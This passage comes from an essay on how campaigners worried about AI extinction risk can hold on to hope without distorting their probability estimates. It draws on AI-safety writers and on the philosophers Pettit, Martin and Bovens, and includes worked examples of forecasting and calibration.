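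Similar ideas don't prove that AI safety writers borrowed from the climate movement either. In an essay on the list, Nate Soares writes that people can feel despair only about something worth saving, so they should treat it as a reminder of what they are fighting for. This is close to Macy's "pain for the world". Duncan Sabien, another writer on the list, suggests defining victory as having done the best one could. Both ideas are much older than the climate movement, and anyone who thinks hard about a probable disaster could arrive at them. A Meetup group for people who dread AI seems to have started from mental health practice instead, since its facilitator trained in peer support with a mental health association. CSER, a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, advertised a talk by SJ Beard on "existential hope", a separate line of thought about the opportunities people might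 have to shape their future.

The list also recommends "heroic responsibility", an idea Havel would probably have disliked. In Yudkowsky's novel, Harry Potter explains it as meaning that whatever happens is always your fault and that trying your best is no excuse. One reader said from experience that people who take this literally conclude they must be partly demonic, because so many horrible things keep happening. Another defended a milder version, in which someone steps forward to clean up a mess they didn't make. This version is sensible, but it still leaves unclear when people who have failed may forgive themselves. Havel's view that work can make sense however it turns out at least provides an answer.

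### Alice, Bob and Carol

The clearest essay on hope by an AI safety writer is Akash's *Fighting without hope*, which is for people who find it hard to keep working on projects they expect to fail. *Fighting without hope* distinguishes between epistemic hope (believing a plan is likely to work), emotional hope (feeling good about the plan), and effort (the time and energy a person puts in).

| | Chance she or he gives the plan | Feels good about it | Works hard on it |
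|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 80% | Yes | Yes |
| Bob | Under 10% | Yes | Yes |
| Carol | Under 10% | No | Yes |

Alice is easy to understand. Bob knows his forecast is grim, but he is proud of himself and his colleagues for taking on something so hard. Carol is frustrated with herself and perhaps with her whole civilisation, but she keeps working. She may do so because she thinks fighting is dignified, out of habit, or to impress her friends. Akash admits that he sometimes feels like Carol, and tells readers in her position that they can "give up hope but stay in the fight".

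In a 2022 post, Yudkowsky announced a loss of epistemic hope in a tone that suggested he had lost emotional hope too. People who have lost both usually stop trying, and Akash thinks this is why some readers took the post to mean that MIRI had given up.

Kaba would say that Carol hopes, because she gets up every day and goes on struggling, while Akash says she has no hope. They agree about what she does, but the table leaves out why she does it, which matters if hope is a choice to act for what one values. If Carol works to impress her friends, she will probably stop when they move away, but she will still have a reason to continue if she works because she thinks people are worth protecting.

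Epistemic hope concerns a plan, so it doesn't have to match a person's p(doom). Carol might put the risk of extinction at only 20% and still think her own project is useless, perhaps because she expects someone else to solve the problem. Alice might be 80% sure that her bill will get through a committee and 90% sure that everyone will die regardless. Anyone who asks them "Are you hopeful?" should say whether they mean the plan or the risk of extinction.

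Akash lists what helps him when he feels low: admirable friends, stubborn fictional characters, and the memory of when the subject first amazed him. He also reminds himself that people can't feel how big large numbers are, and that a career with a small chance of reducing extinction risk may have enormous expected value. He adds that this holds only if the career is not equally likely to increase the risk. If it were, working harder would achieve nothing on average.

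The replies show little agreement in the community on a single practice. One commenter wanted people to recover the tragic kind of heroism, in which the hero gets up again but still loses, rather than the Hollywood kind, in which he wins. But he still held out hope of winning, arguing that people who keep fighting gain time until a new strategy appears "or the cavalry arrives". A health worker in Uganda had a gentler routine of naming ten things to be grateful for each morning, praying, meditating and playing a board game with his wife. Macy's workshops also begin with gratitude, but he did not mention them.

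### Hatfield-Dodds and the missing list

In January 2023, Zac Hatfield-Dodds wrote *Concrete Reasons for Hope about AI* to cheer up his colleagues with evidence. He had left Australia and an unfinished PhD to work at the AI company Anthropic because he thought the danger from AI was urgent. He said that despair has no value in itself and doesn't help anyone act. In a footnote, he explained that he meant people's emotional relationship to the facts, and that an accurate view of the facts is vital.

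Most of the essay is about the facts. Training models to be helpful, honest and harmless had gone better than he expected, and so had interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a model. He thought companies could test a model repeatedly during training and stop before it became dangerous. If one leading company found something very alarming, he thought the others would agree to pause, which might gain six months to two years. He also doubted the "sharp left turn", the idea that an AI's abilities will carry over to new situations while its good behaviour won't. He concluded that nobody has enough evidence to be highly confident of doom.

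These are reasons for a more optimistic forecast. If they are right, readers should lower their p(doom) and may then feel better, but they haven't learned how to practice hope. For readers who find none of the reasons convincing, only the essay's last paragraph helps, where Hatfield-Dodds says that the people working on the problem are lovely and that there is plenty to do.

A reader asked Hatfield-Dodds if he could make a second list, for people who like accurate beliefs, of the truths he had filtered out because they didn't further hope. He replied that he hadn't written the essay that way, and that hope is an "attitude to the facts, not a claim about the facts". He then gave some bad news. He found a 95% chance of human extinction in his lifetime credible and awful, and a p(doom) of about 0.1 less credible than one of about 0.9. He gave interpretability somewhere between no chance and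 a 40% chance of being good enough by the time people really needed it.

Havel could have accepted Hatfield-Dodds's definition, but it doesn't fit the essay's title. If hope is only an attitude, a person doesn't need concrete reasons about language models to have it, and could have it even if every experiment had gone badly. Hatfield-Dodds used "hope" to mean good news in the essay and an attitude in the comments, so the reader's suspicion was reasonable until he separated the two meanings. How worried he was is also clearer from the numbers in his reply than from the essay.

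### A book, an essay and a film

Yudkowsky and Soares gave their 2025 book the bleak title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but called its last chapter "Where There's Life, There's Hope". They point out that many people after the Second World War expected a nuclear war, and that it hasn't happened because people worked to prevent it. The book's title is a conditional, and this leaves room for hope even if its authors are right. Suppose someone is 98% sure that everyone dies if a company builds superintelligence, and thinks there is a 10% chance that governments will stop every company from doing so. Leaving other dangers aside, her p(doom) is

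0.9 × 0.98 ≈ 0.88.

If a campaign raises the chance that governments act to 30%, her p(doom) falls to about 0.69, though she is as pessimistic about superintelligence as before. The nuclear example is a reason to put the chance of government action above zero, but it can't be used to estimate how far above, because nuclear weapons are hard to make in secret and nobody expected to profit from launching them. This is mostly an argument about the forecast, with a request to act on it.

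Nielsen takes AI risk seriously, and he arrived at his stance of "wise optimism" towards it through a personal crisis. He worked on AI from 2011 to 2015 and later began to doubt whether he should be doing science at all. He considered changing careers, becoming an anti-AI activist or taking his book about neural networks offline, but decided that these would be reflexes rather than answers. In his essay, he offers little reassurance about the odds. He thinks that even a perfectly obedient superintelligence would be dangerous, because a doomsday cult could give it orders.

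Nielsen observes that any sufficiently strong argument that AI will kill everyone is likely to lead people to act in ways that prevent it. Malm had argued that climate despair is self-fulfilling because people give up, but a frightening forecast can also prove false because people take it seriously. Which happens depends on whether the audience thinks it can do anything, so a campaigner who publishes a high p(doom) has good reason to also explain what people can do.

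The documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* opened in American cinemas in March 2026. Daniel Roher, who co-directed it, made it because AI frightened him, and Engadget's *The AI Doc's director was "scared shitless" by AI* reports that he saw the film as a kind of "first date" with the technology. He was about to become a father, and he interviewed AI's promoters and critics to find out what sort of world his child would live in. According to Netflix Junkie's *Daniel Roher’s “The AI Doc” Comes With a Warning*, he and co-director Charlie Tyrell say that an apocaloptimist considers everything AI might bring, good and bad, and then "chooses to coordinate with others" to make the future good.

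The second half of that definition describes a practice. It resembles the three steps of active hope (looking at reality, choosing a direction and deciding to act), though nothing suggests that the directors got it from Macy. The first half is much vaguer. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 90% can both look at the full range of possibilities and call themselves apocaloptimists, so the word doesn't indicate what either expects. Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* found more anxiety than technological rigour in the film and little new insight, but allowed that it might suit people who don't follow technology. The word may also suit that audience best, because people who have just learned about the danger may need permission to feel two things at once, while someone who has worried for ten years needs to know what to do next.

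### "Have we already lost?"

In *Have we already lost?* (April 2026), an AI safety researcher asks whether the field has already failed. Losing here means passing a point after which doom is both likely and effectively out of people's control. Someone who puts the probability of doom at 90% can therefore still answer "no" if she thinks people can change the outcome. The researcher answers "no" in the third instalment, which gives reasons for optimism.

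These reasons, like Hatfield-Dodds's, support a more optimistic forecast. Hardly anyone building AI wants to die. American voters distrust AI, although they worry more about jobs and electricity than about extinction. Governments have kept their AI safety institutes going. Simple methods of controlling models had worked for longer than some people expected, and models were still bad at acting covertly. Anthropic, which many had expected to fall behind, was making models as good as OpenAI's. European countries had quarrelled openly with the United States over Greenland, so they might be willing to act against a dangerous American AI project.

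Readers questioned several of these. One pointed out that the European force in Greenland amounted to about 200 troops. Another asked what a European leader could do to slow down Anthropic, then suggested that the Netherlands could refuse to supply the equipment that Taiwan uses to make chips. The same reader doubted that Anthropic's success was good news. It is good news only for people whose plans depend on Anthropic having the best models. For someone who thinks the race itself is the danger, another strong competitor makes things worse.

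A list like this is useful because readers can dispute each item, which they can't do with the word "apocaloptimist". But it goes out of date quickly. A new model that was good at acting covertly would remove one of the reasons for hope, and a campaigner who had relied on the list for motivation would need a new one.

### What campaigners for a pause say

PauseAI published *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* after attacks on Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and on his home. It condemned the attacks and said it understood that some people felt desperate. Alongside its warnings, PauseAI offers "a vision of hope" in which people win a pause by democratic means. The group writes, "We are not so-called doomers," because it believes a pause is "entirely achievable".

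"Achievable" is a modest claim about the world, since it could mean a 60% chance or a 5% chance. The difference matters to a donor choosing between PauseAI and a research group, but not to a campaigner who would work at either chance. PauseAI seems to be trying to keep frightened people inside a peaceful movement. It suggests that some of them turn to violence because they have lost faith in democracy, which is plausible, but it offers no evidence beyond the attacks themselves.

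However, it says it rejects personal attacks because they are wrong, whether or not they would help, so its case against violence doesn't depend on hope. This is wise. Members who were peaceful only because they expected peaceful methods to work might change their minds after a few lost votes.

Members may get more hope from meeting one another than from the argument. According to an automatically generated summary of *reflections on pausecon 2026*, attending PauseAI's conference made the author more optimistic and more willing to campaign, even though the protest there attracted little outside attention. This is only one person's experience, but it fits Thunberg's view that hope follows action. Whether the new optimism was justified depends on whether the author saw evidence that a campaign might succeed, such as capable organisers, or just enjoyed a day among friends.

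### How likely and how soon

When PauseAI appeals to scientific opinion, it quotes Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance of extinction and states that the estimate covers three decades. The period matters as much as the percentage, because a 15% chance spread evenly over thirty years is about half a percent a year, while the same chance over two years is about 8% a year.

People who worry about AI disagree widely about how much time is left. Laiba Rehman, the student who put her degree on hold, thinks extinction could come within two years. In 2024 Nielsen guessed, without much confidence, that superintelligence was most likely one to three decades away, unless people took strong action or some disaster intervened. He thought there was a considerable chance that it would come earlier or later than that.

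Two people can agree that superhuman AI will arrive in 2028 and disagree completely about whether it will kill anyone, so a date for superintelligence doesn't imply a particular p(doom). But the date matters a great deal to someone deciding how to act. Suppose a teacher could spend the next four years training young safety researchers. If she thinks there is a 60% chance that the decisive systems will arrive before her students finish, the programme has at most a 40% chance of helping, and she might do better to call legislators this week. If she accepts Nielsen's guess, teaching for four years looks like an excellent use of her time.

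A short deadline also makes some kinds of hope harder to maintain than others. Solnit's stories of campaigns that took fifty or eighty years to succeed are little comfort to someone who expects to have three. Kaba's daily discipline suits a short deadline better, because it involves only doing the next best thing. But a person who thinks she has three years must still choose between exhausting herself and working at a pace she could sustain if she turned out to be wrong. The disagreement among forecasters is a good reason to choose the sustainable pace, since a campaigner who collapses in 2028 won't be able to help if the danger comes in 2040.

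### Why extinction leaves less room for partial success

The climate activist who commented on the mental health list wrote that the climate movement had "already critically lost in many ways". Climate activists can say this and keep working because warming comes in degrees and each fraction of a degree they prevent reduces the harm, but after extinction nobody would be left to do the same.

If a campaign lowers the risk of extinction from 50% to 49%, it saves everybody in one out of a hundred possible worlds. In 49 of the others everyone dies anyway, and in 50 people would have survived without it. On average this is an enormous achievement, but the campaigners have a 99% chance of making no difference to who lives, and they will never find out which world they are in. Someone who closes a coal plant, by contrast, makes a tiny difference to the temperature in almost every world, whatever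 the rest of humanity does.

Akash draws strength from Irena Sendler, who smuggled Jewish children out of the Warsaw ghetto. Sendler couldn't stop the genocide, but each child she got out remained a success even though others later died. People trying to prevent extinction can't save lives one at a time in this way, so their work can feel very different from hers even when the expected value is the same.

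AI campaigners can still have partial successes. A catastrophe may kill many people without killing everyone, and even an AI takeover might leave people alive for a while. Hatfield-Dodds expects that humanity would go extinct within decades if AI disempowered it, but he says such events are extremely hard to predict. He is more hopeful about earlier failures, because if people can switch off the first very powerful system, engineers can rebuild it and try again. Much safety research can be seen as an attempt to make failures easier to recover from, so that people working on AI get the second chances that climate activists take for granted.

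The volunteer from Extinction Rebellion UK was marching about energy, jobs and democratic control, and she can make gradual progress on all of these. But a broad movement risks counting smaller wins as progress on the largest issue. For example, a law limiting data centres' water use is worth having, but it may not save any lives.

Delay is the partial success that matters most. Suppose superintelligence is certain to kill everyone now alive, and they would otherwise live another forty years on average. A treaty that delays it by one year gives eight billion people an extra year each, or 2.5% of the life they stood to lose. For them, that is worth about as much as cutting the risk from 100% to 97.5%. They would also know they had received the extra year, whereas they couldn't know whether they had benefited from a small reduction in risk. People who care mainly about future generations will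 value the year much less, unless researchers or governments use it to lower the risk.

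## Whether the practice evades honest credences

If somebody asks a campaigner for the odds and she talks about hope instead, a listener may suspect her of dodging the question. The suspicion could mean four different things. Suppose the treaty she is campaigning for has a 5% chance of success, based on the evidence.

- Hope has raised her credence. After a year of friendly meetings she believes 30%, though no new evidence has come in.
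- She still believes 5%, but she avoids saying so, or she has stopped checking whether the figure should now be 2%.
- She states and revises her credence honestly, but hope keeps her working on a plan she should have dropped.
- Her forecast and her plan are both sound, but what she calls hope is only commitment, and the warmer word comforts her and her donors more than the odds justify.

She could commit any one of these faults without the others. The philosophers Philip Pettit, Adrienne Martin and Luc Bovens have each given a different account of what a hopeful person does with a low probability, and the differences matter here.

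### Pettit and the builder's estimate

*Hope and Its Place in Mind* (Pettit 2004) begins with advice for people renovating their houses. If the builder quotes $100,000, they should plan as if he will charge $110,000. The homeowner needn't believe the higher figure. She puts her own belief "offline", as Pettit says, and chooses her tiles and curtains as if the work will cost $110,000. Sticking to that figure protects her from an overrun and keeps her from reopening the budget whenever the price of timber changes.

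Pettit thinks people do the same thing in the other direction when they hope. Someone whose credence is so low that she might lose heart acts as if success were likely, or at least had a good chance. He calls this "cognitive resolve". It keeps a bleak estimate from paralysing her and keeps her steady when the estimate changes with the news. He says many people find a 10% chance so depressing that they try less, which lowers the chance further. By acting as if the odds were better, they can "give success the 10 percent chance it really has".

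On this account, hope doesn't have to raise anyone's credence. The campaigner still puts the chance of success at 5% and can say so. Pettit denies that she is deceiving herself, because she can tell anyone who asks what she is doing and why.

Pettit is less reassuring about whether a hopeful person will revise her credence. He allows that she may ask a friend not to take her through the evidence, because her hope might not survive it. He is right that this isn't a lie, but a campaigner who stops listening in March will have a credence nine months out of date by December, and she may quote it sincerely. Wrigley, Watts and colleagues (2023), in *Hope and Exploitation in Commercial Provision of Assisted Reproductive Technologies*, count refusing to engage with information about the odds among the ways that false hope arises. The campaigner could avoid this by reviewing all the evidence, good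 and bad, on a set date, perhaps the first Monday of each quarter. Leaving it alone between reviews would give her the stability that Pettit wants.

Groups find it harder than individuals to keep their credences honest. Pettit says that people who must act together escape their doubts about one another by making "a ceremony" of agreeing to act as if everyone will contribute and the joint effort will succeed. In his view, groups fall apart when members return to their private, usually gloomier beliefs. This describes campaigns well and suggests how they could come to discourage honest forecasts. If fifty volunteers have agreed to act as if the treaty will pass, a member who says "5%" at a meeting sounds like somebody who is about to leave. Nobody has to tell her to keep quiet, because she can see how the others react. The organisers would do better to announce the 5% at the start, so that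 the volunteers agree to work at those odds.

Anna Salamon of the Center for Applied Rationality, which has run workshops on reasoning, trained herself to do something similar. In *Believing In* (2024), she distinguishes predicting that a project will succeed from "believing in" it, which she compares to backing a fundraiser. When she writes a difficult email, she may "believe in" finishing within three hours, so that she doesn't waste several minutes on one sentence, while predicting that it will take longer. She learned to keep the two apart partly by playing difficult games for about 20 hours, trying her hardest to win while knowing she would probably lose. This is one person's experience, and she says she is particularly curious how well it works with teams.

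### Martin and the two patients

Martin's account of hope in *How We Hope* (2013) requires no pretence. Her main example, as retold in Stonestreet's review of the book, is of Alan and Bess, two people with advanced cancer who have run out of standard treatments. Both badly want a cure, and they join an early drug trial knowing that the drug has a 1% chance of helping them. Alan says he joined to help future patients, while Bess says she joined for the 1% chance.

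Martin explains the difference between Alan and Bess without assigning them different probabilities. Bess treats a 1% chance as good enough for her desire for a cure to count as a reason to make plans, daydream about recovery and feel cheerful. Martin calls this the "licensing stance". Alan also believes the chance is 1% but doesn't give himself the same licence. Bess's estimate has to match the evidence, so she would be irrational to raise it. Whether 1% is good enough is a practical question, which she answers by asking whether hoping serves her other ends. If someone challenges her, she can say that she knows the chance is remote but needs hope to hold herself together.

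According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Martin argues against Pettit that hopeful people usually say the actual chances are good enough to try, not that they are acting as if the chances were higher. Many activists talk this way, such as the Extinction Rebellion member who thought it was worth trying even with a one-in-a-million chance.

So Martin's campaigner can say "5%, and that's enough for me". If the figure drops to 1%, she has to reconsider whether it is enough. She can still mislead people by emphasis. Fredericks (2016), in *How We Hope*, another review of the book, contrasts a person who says "It is unlikely, but possible" with one who says "It is possible, but unlikely." Both report the same odds, but unless she gives the number, a speaker who always ends on "possible" can leave a crowd with a higher figure than her own without saying anything false.

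One worry about Martin's account is that "good enough" has no fixed threshold, so a person could license almost anything by saying it keeps her going. Martin can reply that the licence depends on all of a person's ends. Bess might reasonably plan a holiday for next spring, but if she also wants to provide for her children, a 1% chance doesn't license her to spend their inheritance. Moellendorf, in *Hope and Reasons*, argues that hope is permitted only if a person has adequate reasons for it.

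Stonestreet raises the different problem of how to understand a patient who says "I can't help hoping." If a person can hope against her own judgement, deciding not to let hope affect her credence may not be enough to prevent it.

Martin also describes a hope that no evidence could shake. Plenty Coups, a chief of the Crow people, kept faith that they would find a new way of life when the old one, built on hunting and on war with other tribes, was becoming impossible. He couldn't picture the new life, so no event could show that it wasn't coming. Perhaps he had no better option. But a treaty has a text and a list of signatories, so people can check whether it exists and who has joined. A campaigner who responds to lost votes by hoping for "some kind of awakening" instead has moved to a hope that nobody can check, and she should say so if she has given up on the treaty.

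### Bovens on picturing success

Bovens thinks that to hope for something, a person must desire it, be uncertain whether it will happen, and spend some time picturing what success would be like. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, *The value of hope* (Bovens 1999) defends hope even where it can't affect the outcome. Bovens argues that the picturing is pleasant in itself and teaches people about themselves, and that thinking about how someone might flourish is part of loving them.

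Bovens (2021), in *What Is Hope?*, adds some practical benefits of picturing success. It gives people a rest from their troubles and makes it easier to persist. It may also lead them to think of new routes to the goal or discover that they want something else. For example, a journalist who daydreams about a Pulitzer Prize might realise that she would rather be useful than famous.

Bovens also thinks hope can improve a decision without changing any probability. The economist Paul Samuelson offered his colleagues a coin toss in which they could win $200 or lose $100. The bet is worth $50 on average, but one colleague would accept only if he could play a hundred times. He would then lose money only if he lost at least 67 tosses, and the chance of that is less than 1 in 2,000. Bovens thinks people who turn down the single toss are fixated on the loss, and hope helps by turning their attention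 to the gain. (When the gamble is a bad one, fear is more useful.) A campaigner can't repeat a treaty campaign a hundred times, so she can't accept the gamble for the colleague's reason, but she may still need help to stop fixating on the 95% chance of failure.

Bovens is more open than Pettit about how hope affects beliefs. He says people find it harder to stick to the evidence while they are hoping, just as they find it harder to resist peanuts that are within reach. He suggests two explanations. One is that people can mistake vivid mental images for reality, as they do with some childhood memories. The other is that hope sometimes does improve the odds, as when someone who hopes to clear a creek jumps better, and people wrongly generalize to things hope can't influence, such as Sunday's weather.

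The campaigner can work out how much her hope justifies raising her estimate of the treaty's chance. If a year of her work adds 0.02 percentage points, then a hope that keeps her working for that year can raise the chance from 5% to 5.02%. If she feels that her hope has made success much more likely than that, she is thinking wishfully.

Cancer trials offer some evidence about how often hope and accurate forecasts coexist. About 5% of patients in early trials of cancer drugs respond to the treatment, according to *The ‘false hope’ argument in discussions on expanded access to investigational drugs*, so their odds resemble the campaigner's. *Hope and meaning-making in phase 1 oncology trials*, a review of interview studies, found that participants generally accepted that the trial wasn't expected to treat them, but hoped that it would. Some compared it to holding a lottery ticket. One of the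 studies suggested that patients understood their trial poorly, and people who can recite the odds to an interviewer may privately believe their own are better. Still, the review is good evidence that people can hope strongly without misjudging their chances. Denial-based hope requires an overly optimistic forecast, but the main advocates of hope as a practice don't recommend it.

### A year on project A or project B

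Suppose the campaigner can spend a year on one of two projects. Project A, a petition with famous signatories, would raise the treaty's chance of success by 0.01 percentage points. Project B, a round of visits to undecided legislators on one committee, would raise it by 0.02 percentage points.

With A: 5% + 0.01% = 5.01%

With B: 5% + 0.02% = 5.02%

The 5% is the same in both lines, so her choice depends on the difference of 0.01 points, which favours B. She can make this decision without settling whether 5% is too gloomy.

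She does need the 0.01 and the 0.02, and these are much easier to get wrong. She also needs some reason to think they are above zero, and uncertainty about the outcome can't provide one, as with Solnit's argument. She might estimate that the petition matters only if governments put the treaty to a popular vote, which has a 1% chance, and that it would swing such a vote one time in 100. She might also estimate that the visits matter only if the committee is evenly split, which has a 4% chance, and that they would tip such a split one time in 200.

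A: 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01 points

B: 0.04 × 0.005 = 0.0002, or 0.02 points

Now suppose she spends her evenings picturing the petition being read to a cheering crowd, and her estimate of the chance of a popular vote gradually rises from 1% to 5%. Project A now seems to add 0.05 points, so she chooses it and achieves half of what she could have. She has adopted a comfortable improbability, though a small one. Her forecast for the treaty has hardly moved, and anyone who asked for it would still hear "about 5%" and think her sober. Checking the treaty forecast therefore isn't enough to find out whether hope has done harm.

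Hope does no harm if it leaves both estimates unchanged and only keeps her working on B. If she would otherwise have quit after six months, and the visits achieve about the same amount each month, her hope is worth 0.01 points.

If someone has no other way to keep going, a year spent on A under the illusion is better than giving up and achieving nothing. But she could have worked on B, and someone who has illusions about a petition will also be slow to notice if it is annoying the legislators.

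For some choices the 5% does matter. Suppose project C is to draft inspection rules that would make the treaty 0.2% more valuable if it passed. If the treaty is worth 100 units, the rules would add 0.2 units, so C is worth 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 units, while B is worth 0.0002 × 100 = 0.02. But if the campaigner takes Pettit's advice and acts as if the treaty had a 50% chance, C seems to be worth 0.1, five times as much as B. Like Jane with her telephone chain, she needs her real odds to choose a project. On Martin's account this mistake is easier to avoid, because the campaigner uses only one set of odds.

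Hope can also keep people on a plan that has stopped making sense. Reddy warns in *Hope as a Human Rights Practice* (2025) that some types of hope are counterproductive or even dangerous. This can happen in fertility treatment. Wrigley and colleagues report that, on average, about 24% of IVF cycles lead to a live birth. In an English study from the early 1990s, patients said that hope kept them going, but it also left them unable to reach the point of stopping. Patients have also reported that they would continue while any chance remained, unless they ran out of options or their doctor advised them to stop.

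Each decision to continue can look reasonable. A couple with a steady 24% chance of success per attempt would fail three times in a row about 44% of the time (0.76³ ≈ 0.44), so three failures don't prove that they should give up. Clinics sell people in this position extra treatments, many of which have little good evidence behind them. Wrigley and colleagues argue that a clinic can exploit patients' hopes even when the patients understand the evidence perfectly. An organisation that raises money from frightened people for a campaign with a 5% chance of success should also worry about exploiting their hopes.

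None of the three philosophers gives a complete answer to this charge. Pettit's advice to hold steady while the evidence changes could make the problem worse. Martin would have the campaigner ask whether hoping still serves her ends. This is the right question, but the campaigner may not ask it until somebody makes her. Bovens recognises the danger and gives the example of a person who stays with a drinker because she hopes he will quit.

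### Hope or only commitment

In *Hopeful Pessimism*, van der Lugt recommends "blue hope", which doesn't depend on good odds, and contrasts it with "green hope", which expects good things to happen. The names come from two versions of a painting by G. F. Watts (Mares 2025, *Imagine Sisyphus happy*), and blue hope is based on Havel's idea of hope.

*Hope Without God?*, a review in First Things, objects that without God, this kind of hope is "nothing more than a slogan". The reviewer argues that activists' hope is irrational if they believe it is too late to limit warming in any meaningful way, and that they aren't really pessimists if they privately don't believe this.

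The objection that the practice evades honest credences leaves out people like the treaty campaigner, who thinks she will probably lose but might not. She is a pessimist, but on the standard account she still hopes. It also leaves out climate activists who expect to miss every target and still want to prevent a fraction of a degree of warming. The objection works better against somebody whose credence in success is zero. She may be behaving admirably, but if she calls what she is doing hope, people will think she sees a chance of success.

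If a campaigner gives a treaty a chance above zero, whether "hope" is the accurate word depends on what else she does. On Bovens's account, she isn't hoping for the treaty if she has trained herself to think only about the next phone call and never pictures it being signed. On Martin's account, she must treat her 5% credence as a reason for at least some of her plans and feelings. By either standard, some people who say they practise hope are only committed, which is no criticism of them.

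But people who talk about commitment can be dishonest too. Someone who decides to campaign for ten years may know that most people who make such decisions stop much sooner. If a decision is serious only when a person believes she will carry it out, then to decide seriously she has to believe something against the evidence. Rioux argues that she can instead make a serious decision while only hoping to carry it out. A campaigner who thinks she has a 30% chance of lasting ten years can admit this and still start, and it is more honest for her to say "I hope to" than "I will".

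The director can fairly take comfort from anything she believes, such as that a 5% chance of success is better than nothing, or that the work is worth doing. A donor's comfort is easier to test. Suppose he feels reassured when the director talks about hope, then learns that the chance is 5% and wants his money back. He took "hope" as a forecast, and the director let him. A donor who knew the figure and gave anyway can't complain that he was misled in this way.

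### Signs of practice and signs of evasion

Nobody can see another person's credence, so an observer has to go by what the campaigner writes, says and does.

She should write down forecasts and score them. The fate of the treaty itself is almost useless for this. If project B works exactly as she thinks, the chance of failure is 94.98% instead of 95%, so a failure would tell an observer practically nothing about her judgement or her plan. She needs forecasts that resolve sooner, such as whether a particular senator will back the bill by June. Suppose she makes twenty of these at 30% each and only two come true, when she should have expected about six. If the events are independent, well-judged forecasts would do that badly only about 4% of the time, so she is probably too hopeful. She can also calculate a Brier score, which is the average of

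(forecast − result)²,

where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. Her score is 0.13. If she had said 10% each time, it would have been 0.09.

An observer can also check how her forecast for the treaty changes over time. If her 5% is spread evenly over ten years and nothing much happens in the first five, it should fall to about 2.5% by then, because half the time has gone. A pessimist who updates honestly will therefore usually see her forecast fall. If it is still exactly 5% a month before the deadline, she has probably stopped looking at the evidence.

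A movement leader should give every audience the same probability. A rally speech doesn't need a number, but if a journalist asks for one afterwards, she should give the same one she put in the grant application and tells her sister. Salamon has a useful test for everything else a leader says, which is whether it would still have its intended effect if listeners could see how the leader came to say it. "I'm giving this campaign five years of my life" passes, but "We're going to win" fails if the leader says it only to make volunteers work harder. Hatfield-Dodds did fairly well by this standard when a reader asked for the bad news he had left out and he replied with numbers.

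Finally, she should decide in advance what would make her drop a plan. Suppose she will visit 40 legislators, each of whom has a 15% chance of signing a statement of support if the visits work and a 3% chance if they don't. She could resolve to stop if fewer than three have signed by December. If the legislators decide independently, she would drop a working plan about 5% of the time and a useless one about 88% of the time. She should give the rule to a colleague, because by December she will probably have found reasons to continue.

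Someone who practises hope can drop a plan and look for a better one without dropping the cause. After a few years, she should be able to name several plans she has given up. If she has never given one up, either she has been lucky or she has attached her hope to a particular method.

These signs aren't proof, because a campaigner can improve her scores by forecasting easy things, and one who keeps no records may be disorganised rather than evasive. The signs also work better for forecasts about treaties than for forecasts about extinction, since nobody could score a forecast of extinction that came true.

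### Despair distorts credences too

The critics assume that hope is the main threat to honest forecasting. William James doubted a similar assumption when he defended religious faith, asking for proof that "dupery through hope" is so much worse than "dupery through fear" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia).

The man who resigned from the treaty campaign also has a motive to believe the treaty was always hopeless, because then he was right to leave and needn't feel guilty about the colleagues he left behind. He no longer reads the news, so he will miss any good news, and his 5% estimate can go out of date as easily as that of a hopeful person who won't listen to her friend.

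Gloom can also bring status. In a group that admires people for facing grim facts, the member with the highest p(doom) can seem the bravest or the best informed, while someone who says 5% is assumed to have missed something and has to explain herself. Kundera made a similar accusation against Havel. Bovens tells a Jewish story about a rabbi who advises a farmer on his sick goat. When the goat dies, the rabbi says it is unfortunate, because he still had so much good advice to give. People who have built a reputation on warning about a disaster may likewise be a little reluctant to hear that it has become less likely.

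This doesn't show that any particular pessimist is posing. Pessimists can lose sleep and friends over their views, and those who correctly predict extinction won't live to receive credit for it. Pessimists who name a year risk ridicule if it passes without catastrophe, but they can avoid that risk by never giving a date. Undated forecasts of doom therefore deserve as much suspicion as undated promises of victory.

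Van der Lugt thinks pessimism encourages people to assess more honestly what is working and what isn't, according to New Humanist's *Why pessimists are best at finding hope in the darkness*. This is plausible for pessimists who keep working, because they expected little and can admit a failure without losing their reason to go on. It is less plausible for people who have stopped, since they have no plan left to assess.

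Other people's excessive gloom doesn't excuse the errors of hopeful people, but it is a reason not to assume that the gloomier of two forecasts is the more honest one. The same records can reveal either bias. If the man who resigned gives each of twenty possible pieces of good news a 5% chance and four of them come true, he has probably been too gloomy, because as many as four would come true less than 2% of the time if his forecasts were well judged. Despair can also distort the choice between the two projects, because someone who rounds both 0.01 and 0.02 down to zero will see no reason to prefer B, even though it would do twice as much good.
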